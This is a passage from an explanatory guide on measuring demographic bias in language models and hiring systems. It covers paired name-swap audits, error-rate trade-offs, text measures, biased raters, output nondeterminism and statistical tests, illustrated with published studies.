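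*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an earlier design that calculated the share of the total influence on a score that came from protected characteristics. This share could be high even for an applicant so far below the cut-off that the decision had no prospect of changing. The researchers tested how well the share identified the decisions that flipped. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.265, compared with 0.963 for the size of the change in the applicant's score.

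A decision can flip only if the score changes, but the size of the change doesn't measure how close the score was to the cut-off. An auditor who can see the scores should report the average change, the flip rate and the number of applications that were close to the cut-off.

### Accuracy and error rates

Where a right answer exists, an auditor can also check whether the model makes more mistakes for one group. Suppose experts judge that 50 of the 100 applications come from qualified candidates. Changing the name doesn't change the qualifications, so the same 50 are qualified in both versions.

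| | Male versions | Female versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 42 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions ÷ all decisions) | 74% | 77% |
| False negative rate (qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified) | 16% | 28% |
| False positive rate (unqualified but shortlisted ÷ all unqualified) | 36% | 18% |

The model is 3 percentage points more accurate with women's names, yet it rejects 28 per cent of qualified women and only 16 per cent of qualified men. Its accuracy is higher for women because it accepts fewer unqualified women, with a gap of 18 points between the sexes. This gap and the 12-point gap in rejections of qualified candidates show that the model applies a stricter standard to women. An auditor who reported only accuracy would conclude that it serves women slightly better.

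In *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral*, Ahmed and Sadka measured how accurately Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered medical exam questions. They changed the patient's gender, ethnicity or age in ways meant to leave the right answer the same, which gave them 4,659 questions. Accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points between versions, and no difference was statistically significant.

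The auditors interpret this result as evidence of fairness, but their test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.7 points or more. The audit is therefore good evidence against a large gap but weak evidence against one of 3 or 4 points. They also checked the altered questions by hand, but established only that more than 95 per cent kept their meaning and right answer. If a few per cent did not, errors in the answer key could create or hide a gap of a few points.

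### Why selection rates and error rates conflict

When groups have different base rates, meaning that different shares of them are qualified, a useful model generally cannot both select the same share of each group and make mistakes equally often for each.

A model's selection rate for a group is made up of qualified people it correctly selects and unqualified people it selects by mistake. If b is the base rate, T is the share of qualified people selected and E is the share of unqualified people selected, then:

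selection rate = b × T + (1 − b) × E

If T and E are the same for two groups, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives:

difference in selection rates = (b₁ − b₂) × (T − E)

The result is zero only if the base rates are equal or if T equals E. In the second case, the model selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, so it is useless for telling them apart.

Suppose 60 per cent of applicants in group A and 40 per cent in group B are qualified, and a model selects 80 per cent of the qualified and 20 per cent of the unqualified people from each group. It selects 56 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.79, so the model narrowly fails the four-fifths rule even though its error rates are the same for both groups. To equalise the selection rates, the employer would have to reject more qualified people from group A or accept more unqualified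 people from group B.

Another possible standard is that the people selected from each group should be equally likely to be qualified. The model fails this standard too, because about 86 per cent of those it selects from group A are qualified, compared with 73 per cent from group B.

In 2016, journalists examined COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the software's predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, only perfect predictions could have met both standards.

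The formula doesn't determine which standard is right, and the base rates themselves may be unfair. If "qualified" means rated highly by past managers, and those managers underrated women, the measured base rate for women will be too low. Equal error rates would then reproduce the managers' bias.

Paired prompts avoid the conflict because every application appears once as male and once as female. The two groups are otherwise identical, so b₁ − b₂ is zero and equal error rates guarantee equal selection rates. The 15-point gap in the example therefore can't result from differences in qualifications. For this reason, *EQUITRIAGE* prioritizes its paired results over comparisons of whole groups.

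Paired tests can also be more precise, because differences between applicants cancel out within each pair. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, describes a study of AI hiring in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. When the researchers changed only names and pronouns in the application materials, 11 models gave women and ethnic minorities slightly higher ratings than White men.

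Real groups of male and female applicants differ in more than gender, so a model that passes a paired test on every measure could still select far fewer women in practice, for instance by relying on previous salaries.

### Effects that cancel out or combine

If the model had instead shortlisted 12 applications only when presented as male and 12 only when presented as female, the difference in rates would be zero, and the impact ratio and odds ratio would both be 1. The flip rate would still be 24 per cent. Some or all of these flips might be random, but the model might also be shortlisting men more often for engineering jobs and women more often for nursing jobs.

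*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs* (2026) uses test cases in which two people favour different decisions, and the researchers swap which of them is the man. They measure separately how often the model changes sides and whether it tends to side with men or women. They also count how often a model changes sides but states that gender had no influence.

A high flip rate with no overall direction is a reason to look at each type of job separately. The auditor should choose the types before testing, to limit false alarms.

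Effects can also cancel out between stages of hiring. Under the EEOC guidelines, federal agencies usually don't examine the parts of a selection process if the final result shows no adverse impact. A screening model with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women could therefore go unexamined if later interviews favoured women enough to compensate, even though the women the model rejected would never reach those interviews.

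Averages can also hide how a model treats people with a particular combination of characteristics, such as older women. The next table gives invented shortlisting rates for four groups of equal size.

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| 50 and over | 65% | 45% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The model shortlists 45% of older women and younger men, but 65% of older men and younger women. Separate audits of gender and age would each find no gap. To measure the interaction between gender and age, an auditor subtracts the gender gap among younger applicants from the gap among older ones, which gives (45 − 65) − (65 − 45) = −40 percentage points.

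Older women can also do badly when gender and age don't interact, because the two disadvantages multiply. Suppose women are shortlisted at 0.85 times the rate of men of the same age, and older people at 0.85 times the rate of younger people of the same sex. Both impact ratios are above 0.8, but the ratio for older women compared with younger men is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.

*HALF* reports its hiring results for gender, for ethnicity and for the two combined. Reporting every combination of characteristics is impractical. Two genders, six age bands and twenty countries make 240 groups, so even 100 answers per group would require 24,000 answers for a single task. It is better to select a few combinations in advance, based on evidence from human hiring or on complaints.

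### Choosing a measure

The impact ratio suits regulators, who need a measure they can calculate from ordinary records and compare between employers. It should come with each group's size, selection rate and rejection rate. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the model, the mix of applicants or another part of the process caused the gap.

The difference in rates is more useful to a company that deploys a model, because the company can multiply it by its number of applicants to estimate how many people are affected. The company should also check error rates, though this is difficult in hiring because an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. A paired test of its own system can help the company find out whether the model responds to a name.

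Researchers usually want to know how a cue changes a model's answers, so the average difference within pairs is the best main measure for scores and sums of money. Cohen's d is useful for comparing tasks with different scales. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers should publish all four counts from the paired table, because a reader who has only the two overall rates, such as 60 and 45 per cent, can't work out how often decisions flipped in each direction.

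## Measures for open-ended answers

A model's letters, summaries and advice can differ in length, tone, vocabulary and content all at once. They can't be compared directly like salaries or shortlist counts, so the auditor has to choose a property of the text, express it as a number and compare the numbers between groups. Any such measure misses some of the differences between the texts.

| Measure | What the auditor records | What it can miss |
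|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of requests the model declines | Worse answers to the requests it accepts |
| Length | Words per answer | Padding, and short answers that are better |
| Reading level | A school grade estimated from the length of words and sentences | Whether the text is correct or suits its reader |
| Sentiment | How positive or negative the wording is | What the text is positive or negative about |
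| Hedging | Expressions such as "might" and "perhaps" | Whether the caution is justified |
| Topics and words | How often each theme or word appears for each group | Context, and themes the auditor didn't think of |
| Distance between texts | One score for how much two answers differ | What differs, and whom it favours |
| Ratings by people | Judgements of quality, tone or bias | Faults that only an expert would notice |
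| Ratings by another model | The same judgements, on far more answers | Whatever the rating model overlooks or misjudges |

### Refusals, tone and hedging

Refusal rates are of little use for ordinary requests, because current models rarely refuse them. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 30 requests for career advice. Each model received every request eight times, each time beginning with a different description of the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any of its 240 requests.

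The researchers then looked for differences in tone. They counted hedges from a fixed list of 18 expressions and measured sentiment with VADER, a tool that scores a text from −1 to 1, mainly by its positive and negative words. Llama's average sentiment score was 0.55 for answers to older immigrant women and 0.75 for answers to younger immigrant men. GPT-4 hedged most with younger men. The paper describes its hedging figures as rates per 100 words, but the published averages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so they appear to be counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 answers to older US-born women and 22 in its 30 answers to younger US-born men.

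This is weak evidence of bias. The researchers collected only one answer to each prompt and compared all 28 pairs of identities on four measures in both models. That makes 224 comparisons, of which about 11 would look significant by chance even if neither model responded to identity. They didn't correct for this, and they call their results exploratory. Their prompts also required a fixed format of about 120 to 150 words, which left little room for differences in length or content. "You could ask for a promotion" would be counted as timid under a list of hedges, although it may simply offer an option.

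### Reading level and formality

The usual formula for reading level, Flesch–Kincaid, uses only the length of sentences and words:

school grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used this and other measures to test whether a user's writing style affects the documents a model produces. The researchers took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two styles. One had features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" instead of "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other was more direct, a style linguists associate with men. The researchers then gave both versions to GPT-4 and three open models.

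The women-associated style generally produced plainer and less formal documents. The differences were small, though the paper calls them large. In a follow-up test, job applications averaged a reading grade level of 13.3 for the women-associated style and 13.7 for the men-associated one, and emails averaged 9.6 and 9.9. No type of document differed significantly in length in that test, although the abstract describes the answers for the women-associated style as shorter.

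In the same test, the researchers told the model to sign off with a man's or a woman's name. The name had no significant effect on any measure of complexity, so an audit that changed only names would have missed the effect of style.

Copying the style of the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Van Koevering and Field found that a prompt's complexity explained at most 34 per cent of the variation in the answer's complexity. They also suggest that models may treat the style as a sign of gender, but their analysis of a small Llama model gives this little support. The model's internal activity reflected both the style and the gender of the name, but the two signals were largely separate.

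Two features of the design could have exaggerated the effect. Human raters scored the men-associated prompts 4.33 out of 5 for realism, about the same as real prompts, but the women-associated prompts only 3.35. One of these asked to "sort of polish up" a cover letter and contained both "don't you think?" and "don't you agree?". Strange requests may get unusual answers whoever sends them. In another example, a request to compose an email "together" led the model to chat with the user before drafting it. If the measures covered the whole answer, the chat would have lowered the formality score even if the email was just as formal. Scoring only the email would avoid this.

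### Sentiment and topics in care records

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) shows how misleading sentiment can be on its own. Rickman took social workers' notes on 617 older people in London and used Llama 3 to produce a version of each note with the person's gender changed. He kept only pairs of notes whose sentences matched in number and length, and removed notes that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

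Google's Gemma wrote more negative summaries for men than for women, according to both sentiment tools that Rickman used. The summaries for men were more negative because they described more of their health problems. People with more serious problems on record may get more care, so these summaries could benefit men despite their negative sentiment.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
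| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last two rows reflect habits of phrasing. Gemma often described women as coping "despite" their impairments, and it often began their summaries with "The text describes" where a man's would start with his condition. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

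Rickman found the words in the lower part of the table by comparing every word that the models used. Many auditors instead start from a list of words they expect to differ. For example, the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in men's recommendation letters. A list like that is easier to interpret, but it would probably have left out "text", one of the words Rickman found.

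A score for the distance between two texts would have been less useful here. To calculate one, an auditor typically converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the distance between the lists. The score could show that Gemma's summaries of men and women differed, but not that the summaries of women left out more illnesses. It can also be low when a small change in wording matters, as between "take aspirin" and "do not take aspirin". Two runs of the same prompt also differ, so the distance between groups means little unless the auditor compares it with the distance between repeated runs.

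To find out whether Gemma was leaving out women's illnesses or inventing men's, Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes. Rickman found only 18 cases across all four models, so omission was the main cause.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, so the problem isn't common to all models of that generation. The tests on themes probably overstate the certainty of the Gemma results, because they treat each word as independent evidence even though six summaries came from each version of a note. Rickman also didn't test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

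### OpenAI's study of its users

Word counts work poorly when the answers range from code to bedtime stories. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had this problem when they studied whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats, usually through its memory of earlier conversations or through "custom instructions", a short profile that the user writes.

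The researchers took about 1.1 million English prompts that subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early 2024, removed personal information, and generated new answers as if users with different names had sent the prompts. They used only the first message of each chat, since a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. To test for gender bias, they used 30 common American first names. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks covered about a third of all chats, so the researchers also tested a random sample of all chats.

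People could not have read so many answers, so GPT-4o rated them. Its input was a prompt with two unlabelled answers, one generated for a woman's name and one for a man's. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man. It rated each pair twice, once in each order.

Some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. Suppose ChatGPT reads "ECE" as early childhood education half the time and as engineering half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the reverse. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

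net rate = pairs that match the stereotype − pairs that reverse it

In this example the net rate is zero, as it should be, because the name has no effect.

For random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent in all six models tested. Rates were highest on open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 per cent. The other five stayed below 1 per cent on every task. With GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions, so the place a product stores a name can affect the result. GPT-4o also rated the answers on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity, and its ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race.

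To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers asked people to judge about 50 pairs of answers for each type of comparison, with 40 people judging each pair in the gender and race comparisons. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the average human rating.

| What GPT-4o and people rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes, Asian and White names | 0.75 |
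| Stereotypes, Black and White names | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and White names | 0.34 |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 |
| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

The results for gender are therefore more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o also judged that users with women's names received the simpler answer slightly more often than users with men's names (52.1 per cent of pairs, with ties split evenly), but people often disagreed with it about which answer was simpler. The figure of 0.86 comes from pairs chosen to cover the whole range of ratings, including extreme cases, so it doesn't measure how well GPT-4o finds the rare stereotypes among ordinary chats.

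For privacy reasons, OpenAI couldn't show subscribers' chats to the human raters, so it used prompts from public collections for that check. It can't publish the private prompts either, so outsiders can't confirm the 0.1 per cent figure on the same data. For that figure, they have to rely on OpenAI, which built the models, chose the measure and supplied the rater. Outsiders can apply the method to public chats, because OpenAI published the instructions that pass a name to the model through a user's profile, but they can't reproduce ChatGPT's memory exactly.

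Like other audits that change only a name, the study also can't detect any effect of the way women and men write.

### Searching for questions that reveal bias

Outsiders without access to real chats need another source of realistic questions. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) at ETH Zurich used GPT-5 mini to write questions in which the user's sex, race or religion could vary. A second model answered each question three times for each group, and GPT-5 mini compared the answers. The program kept the questions that produced the most bias, rewrote others and shifted towards the subjects that produced the most. After several rounds with five models, the researchers removed unsuitable questions by hand and kept about 400.

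GPT-5 mini rated the strength of any bias from 1 to 5. It also rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the group was to the question and how openly the answers acknowledged the bias, and it recorded whether the bias came from a refusal (0 for no, 1 for yes). The researchers combined these ratings into one score:

score = bias × (1 − relevance ÷ 5) × (1 − acknowledgement ÷ 5) × (1 − refusal ÷ 2)

Suppose the bias is strong (4), the group is irrelevant (1), the answers don't acknowledge the bias (1) and the model refuses nothing (0). The score is then 4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 2.56. If the answers discussed the bias openly (4), the score would fall to 0.64. Lowering the score for openly discussed bias stops the measure from penalising an answer that merely warns the user about a stereotype.

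However, answers with no bias would also score 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64. The paper gives the range as 0 to 5, but this formula can't produce a score above 3.2. None of the nine leading models of 2025 averaged more than 1, which is low, but the formula makes it hard to say how low. The order of the models is easier to interpret. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias, and Grok 4 and Qwen3 235B showed the most.

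In one example, a company founder asked for an email proposing a fair division of shares with two other founders. Grok 4 proposed 40 per cent and the final say on decisions for a man, but an equal third and a role in team building for a woman. Over 65 per cent of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one model. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1 per cent, because the ETH researchers selected questions that tend to provoke bias. Their method is good at finding where a model is biased, but it can't measure how often users encounter the bias. When they used typical names instead of stating the group explicitly, scores fell by about 40 per cent.

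### When the rater is biased

A biased rater can create a gap between groups or hide one. The simplest check is to give it two texts that are identical except for gender. Rickman did this with three sentiment tools before using them on summaries. One gave significantly different scores to the same care notes depending on the person's gender, so Rickman dropped it. That tool would have made a model appear biased even if it wrote identical summaries for men and women.

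The two remaining tools passed the test for gender neutrality, but their scores barely correlated (0.09). As summaries got longer, one tool rated them more positive and the other more negative. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a tool measures tone well.

Group labels can also affect a language model's judgments. When Eloundou and colleagues initially told GPT-4o which group had received each answer, it classified nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the labels, which suggests it was responding to the labels rather than the content. Hiding the labels reduced these false alarms, but this works less well when an answer reveals the group, for instance by using "she".

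A rater may also share the blind spots of the model it is rating, especially if one company made both. OpenAI's researchers tried raters from other companies and reported that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o. This holds for gender, where the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a correlation of 0.85. But for Hispanic and White names, Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69, twice GPT-4o's 0.34. It would also be worth repeating the ETH test with a rater that OpenAI didn't build, to see whether GPT-5 still comes out best.

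How researchers report ties also matters. Van Koevering and Field asked GPT-4 which of two documents had the more competent author. In Human Resources Director's *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (2026), Van Koevering says that GPT-4 chose the output from the men-associated prompts "most of the time". The paper's counts support this only if ties are excluded. Of 103 usable comparisons, GPT-4 chose the men-associated version in 25 and the women-associated version in 11, and called the other 67 ties.

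Human raters are the usual standard for checking a model, but their ratings can also fail to reflect substantial differences between answers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared chatbots giving emotional support in the style of a friend or a therapist. Ordinary people rated the two styles as about equally helpful, although the answers differed substantially in how they treated the user's view of the problem. A patient may likewise be happy with an answer that leaves out an important treatment.

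### When a difference in style affects the help people get

A difference in style affects the help people get if it changes what the reader learns, decides or receives. Opening a summary with "The text describes" may be harmless in a long document, but under a strict word limit it takes up space that could hold a diagnosis. Replacing "delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19" with "health complications" removes facts that a care manager may need. The founder who follows Grok 4's advice loses part of a company, even if the email is polite.

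When a question has a right answer, auditors can directly measure how well a model helps the user. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* did this by swapping the patient's gender in 50 real medical notes and comparing GPT-4o's suggested diagnoses with the patients' discharge diagnoses. For summaries and advice, an auditor can list the essential facts or steps in advance and count how many each answer includes.

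Stereotype ratings don't always show which user got less help. In one of OpenAI's examples, users named Stephanie and Robert asked what "RRSO" meant. ChatGPT correctly told Stephanie that it was an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes, but gave Robert a list of wrong guesses, such as "Retail Risk & Security Officer". GPT-4o and most human raters saw a harmful stereotype in the difference, but that rating doesn't show that Robert got the less helpful answer.

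If the text is meant to persuade someone, the best test is to show both versions to the kind of person who would receive it, without saying which is which. For example, recruiters could read the cover letters from the Johns Hopkins study. A difference of less than half a school grade might not affect whom they interview, and some might prefer the plainer letter.

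## Telling a group difference from random variation

Some decisions that flip when a name changes would also have flipped on a second run of the same prompt. An auditor therefore needs to know how often decisions flip when the prompt is unchanged.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the model draws each word at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

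Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely next token, the same prompt often produces different outputs. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. Companies that run models process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. An auditor's results can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

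These rounding errors are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at temperature 0 that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one run. On another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Everything the model writes after such a point can differ. Thinking Machines sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 words or word fragments. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding barely affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but has a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, so it affects borderline decisions most.

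Thinking Machines also wrote software that keeps the order of additions fixed, which made all 1,000 answers identical. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), fixing the order slows the model's main calculation by about 20 per cent, and results can still differ between types of chip. An outside auditor can't choose the company's software and often can't set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users change it, and Claude Sonnet 5 ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

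Testing at temperature 0 can also misrepresent a product that runs at a higher temperature. Suppose a model that answers only yes or no has a 51 per cent chance of shortlisting an application from Greg and a 49 per cent chance of shortlisting the same application from Emily. At temperature 0 it would always shortlist Greg and never Emily. If the chances were 90 and 60 per cent, it would always shortlist both, hiding the 30-point gap. Auditors should test a model at the settings its users get.

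### The instability floor

The instability floor is the share of decisions that change when an auditor runs the same prompt again. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it for models making hospital decisions. They wrote sixteen cases about invented patients. In each, the model judged how urgent the patient's condition was, ordered tests, received the results, and then decided on admission, drugs and referral.

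The researchers ran every case ten times with identical starting prompts and compared each run with every other, which gave 45 pairs per case. Across six yes-or-no decisions, this made 4,320 comparisons. The main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7 per cent.

| Decision | Instability floor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 0–6.7% |
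| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% | 0–6.2% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0–16.7% |
| Treat as highly urgent | 7.6% | 0–17.1% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% | 5.1–24.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% | 6.4–29.6% |

The figure for controlled drugs may be high because the prompt didn't say what would justify caution, and a vague prompt can produce inconsistent answers even from an otherwise stable model.

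Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs, so the whole floor of random variation came from the other 21. Adding easy cases therefore lowers the floor without making the model more consistent on hard ones. A model with a floor of zero can still be wrong, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Across six models, the floor, or how often a model contradicted itself, ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent of comparisons. The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, were at opposite ends of the range, so an auditor can't guess one model's floor from another's. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the floor to zero for three of the four models run locally and to 2.7 per cent for the fourth. One model hosted by an outside company still contradicted itself in 2.3 per cent of comparisons at that setting. Taking the majority decision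 from five runs reduced Haiku's floor by 39 per cent, but this would not help a product that decides only once per patient.

A small pilot shows how easily an auditor could mistake this instability for bias. When Bellibatlu and colleagues changed the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed. But 5 of 24 also changed when the description stayed exactly the same. (The researchers had reworded one of the prompts used for the White man, so neither count is reliable.)

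### Why a flip rate near the floor doesn't show fairness

Bellibatlu and colleagues use simple algebra to show that a model can be influenced by a name even if changing the name flips its decisions no more often than rerunning the same prompt does.

Let p be the chance that the model shortlists the male version of an application, and q the chance that it shortlists the female version. The decision flips if the model shortlists the man and rejects the woman, or the reverse:

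flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the male version disagree if one is a yes and the other a no, so the floor for that version is 2p(1 − p). For the female version it is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is:

average floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which equals (p − q)². Therefore:

expected flip rate = average floor + (p − q)²

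Because the formula squares the difference, a small difference barely raises the flip rate. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the two floors are 0.50 and 0.48, with an average of 0.49. The difference of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so the flip rate is 0.50, even though with 1,000 applicants the model would shortlist about 100 fewer men than women. Even an auditor who knew the floor exactly would need about 20,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that excess. Comparing the shortlisting rates of 50 and 60 per cent directly would require fewer than 400 pairs for the same chance of detecting the difference.

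An auditor who measures the floor for only one version can be misled even more. In this example, the floor for the male version is 0.50, the same as the flip rate. If the chances were 0.6 for the male version and 0.7 for the other, the flip rate would be 0.46, which is below the male version's floor of 0.48 even though the chances differ by ten points.

### Using the direction of the flips

McNemar's test avoids this problem by counting the flips in each direction. In the earlier invented audit of 100 applications, 25 decisions flipped when the name changed. The woman lost her place in 20 of them and the man in 5. If the name had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, however unstable the model was. In 25 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 happens only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A split of 13 to 12 would give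 the same flip rate but no evidence that the name mattered.

The test needs only one run of each version, and the auditor doesn't have to measure the floor. But it needs enough cases, and it can miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which changing the group moved the chance of a yes by ten percentage points in every case. The table shows how often the test detected the effect.

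| Number of cases | Same direction in every case | Up in half the cases, down in the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

The flip rate was about 12 per cent in both columns. To find out how the model treats one application, the auditor has to run both versions of it many times.

### Many comparisons and few cases

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5 per cent. But an auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons of an unbiased model has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference.

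The Holm correction limits the chance of even one such false alarm. With seven comparisons and a 5 per cent limit, the smallest p-value must be below 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.7 per cent, the next below 5 ÷ 6, and so on until a p-value misses its threshold. The correction becomes very strict with hundreds of comparisons, so researchers often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they call significant. Neither method works if the auditor leaves out comparisons that showed no significant difference.

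Auditors can also overestimate how much evidence they have. Running one case 1,000 times measures precisely how the model handles that case, but gives little evidence about others. The 4,320 comparisons for Haiku came from only sixteen cases. If they had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.7 per cent floor would have been about 7.8 to 9.5 per cent. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each case as one unit and got a wider interval, 5.6 to 11.7 per cent. Auditors need to treat names the same way, because a thousand runs with one name can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that name.

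### Showing that a difference is small

A result that isn't significant may mean that the model treats the groups alike or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. Auditors can help readers judge by reporting the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the audit would probably have found. For an 80 per cent chance of finding it, the usual formula is:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × s ÷ √n

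Here n is the number of independent cases and s is the standard deviation of the differences between paired answers. If s is 10 points and there are 100 cases, the audit can reliably detect a gap as small as 2.8 points. Detecting a gap half that size would take 400 cases.

An equivalence test can show that a difference between groups is smaller than a limit set in advance. The auditor calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and checks whether all of it lies within the limit. If the limit is 2 points in either direction, an interval from −0.5 to 1.2 points passes. An interval from −1 to 3 points is inconclusive, because it includes both zero and differences larger than 2. The auditor has to justify the limit, since almost any model will pass if the limit is wide enough.

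### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews used most of these methods in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). American patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models would repeat this pattern.

Their first study tested four small open models on six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine. Each case had versions with a man and a woman of each of four races. The prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or signaled them only through a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers compared each answer with the one for a White man with the same condition, using the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random draws. Using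 the same seed can remove some of the random variation.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating. Two models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 61 and 83 per cent of answers. An audit using those cases would have found almost no bias in pain ratings because the models were barely assessing the pain. The researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

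In the main tests, no difference between groups was statistically significant after the Holm correction. Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's when given only names. But Young and Matthews used two names per group, and nearly all of the difference came from one of the White men's names, Greg Baker. Patients with that name received an average rating of 7.67, compared with 7.77 for Todd Walsh, the other White man, and 7.73 to 7.83 for the remaining fourteen names. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit could have suggested a bias against White men. The researchers didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so it could also be due to chance.

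Six cases were too few for firm conclusions about opioids. The pain ratings were equivalent within one point, but gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids remained possible. When the case is the unit of analysis, six cases can't produce a significant result after correction. The difference in each case can go in either direction, which gives 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 ÷ 64, or 3.1 per cent. The Holm correction for seven comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.7 per cent.

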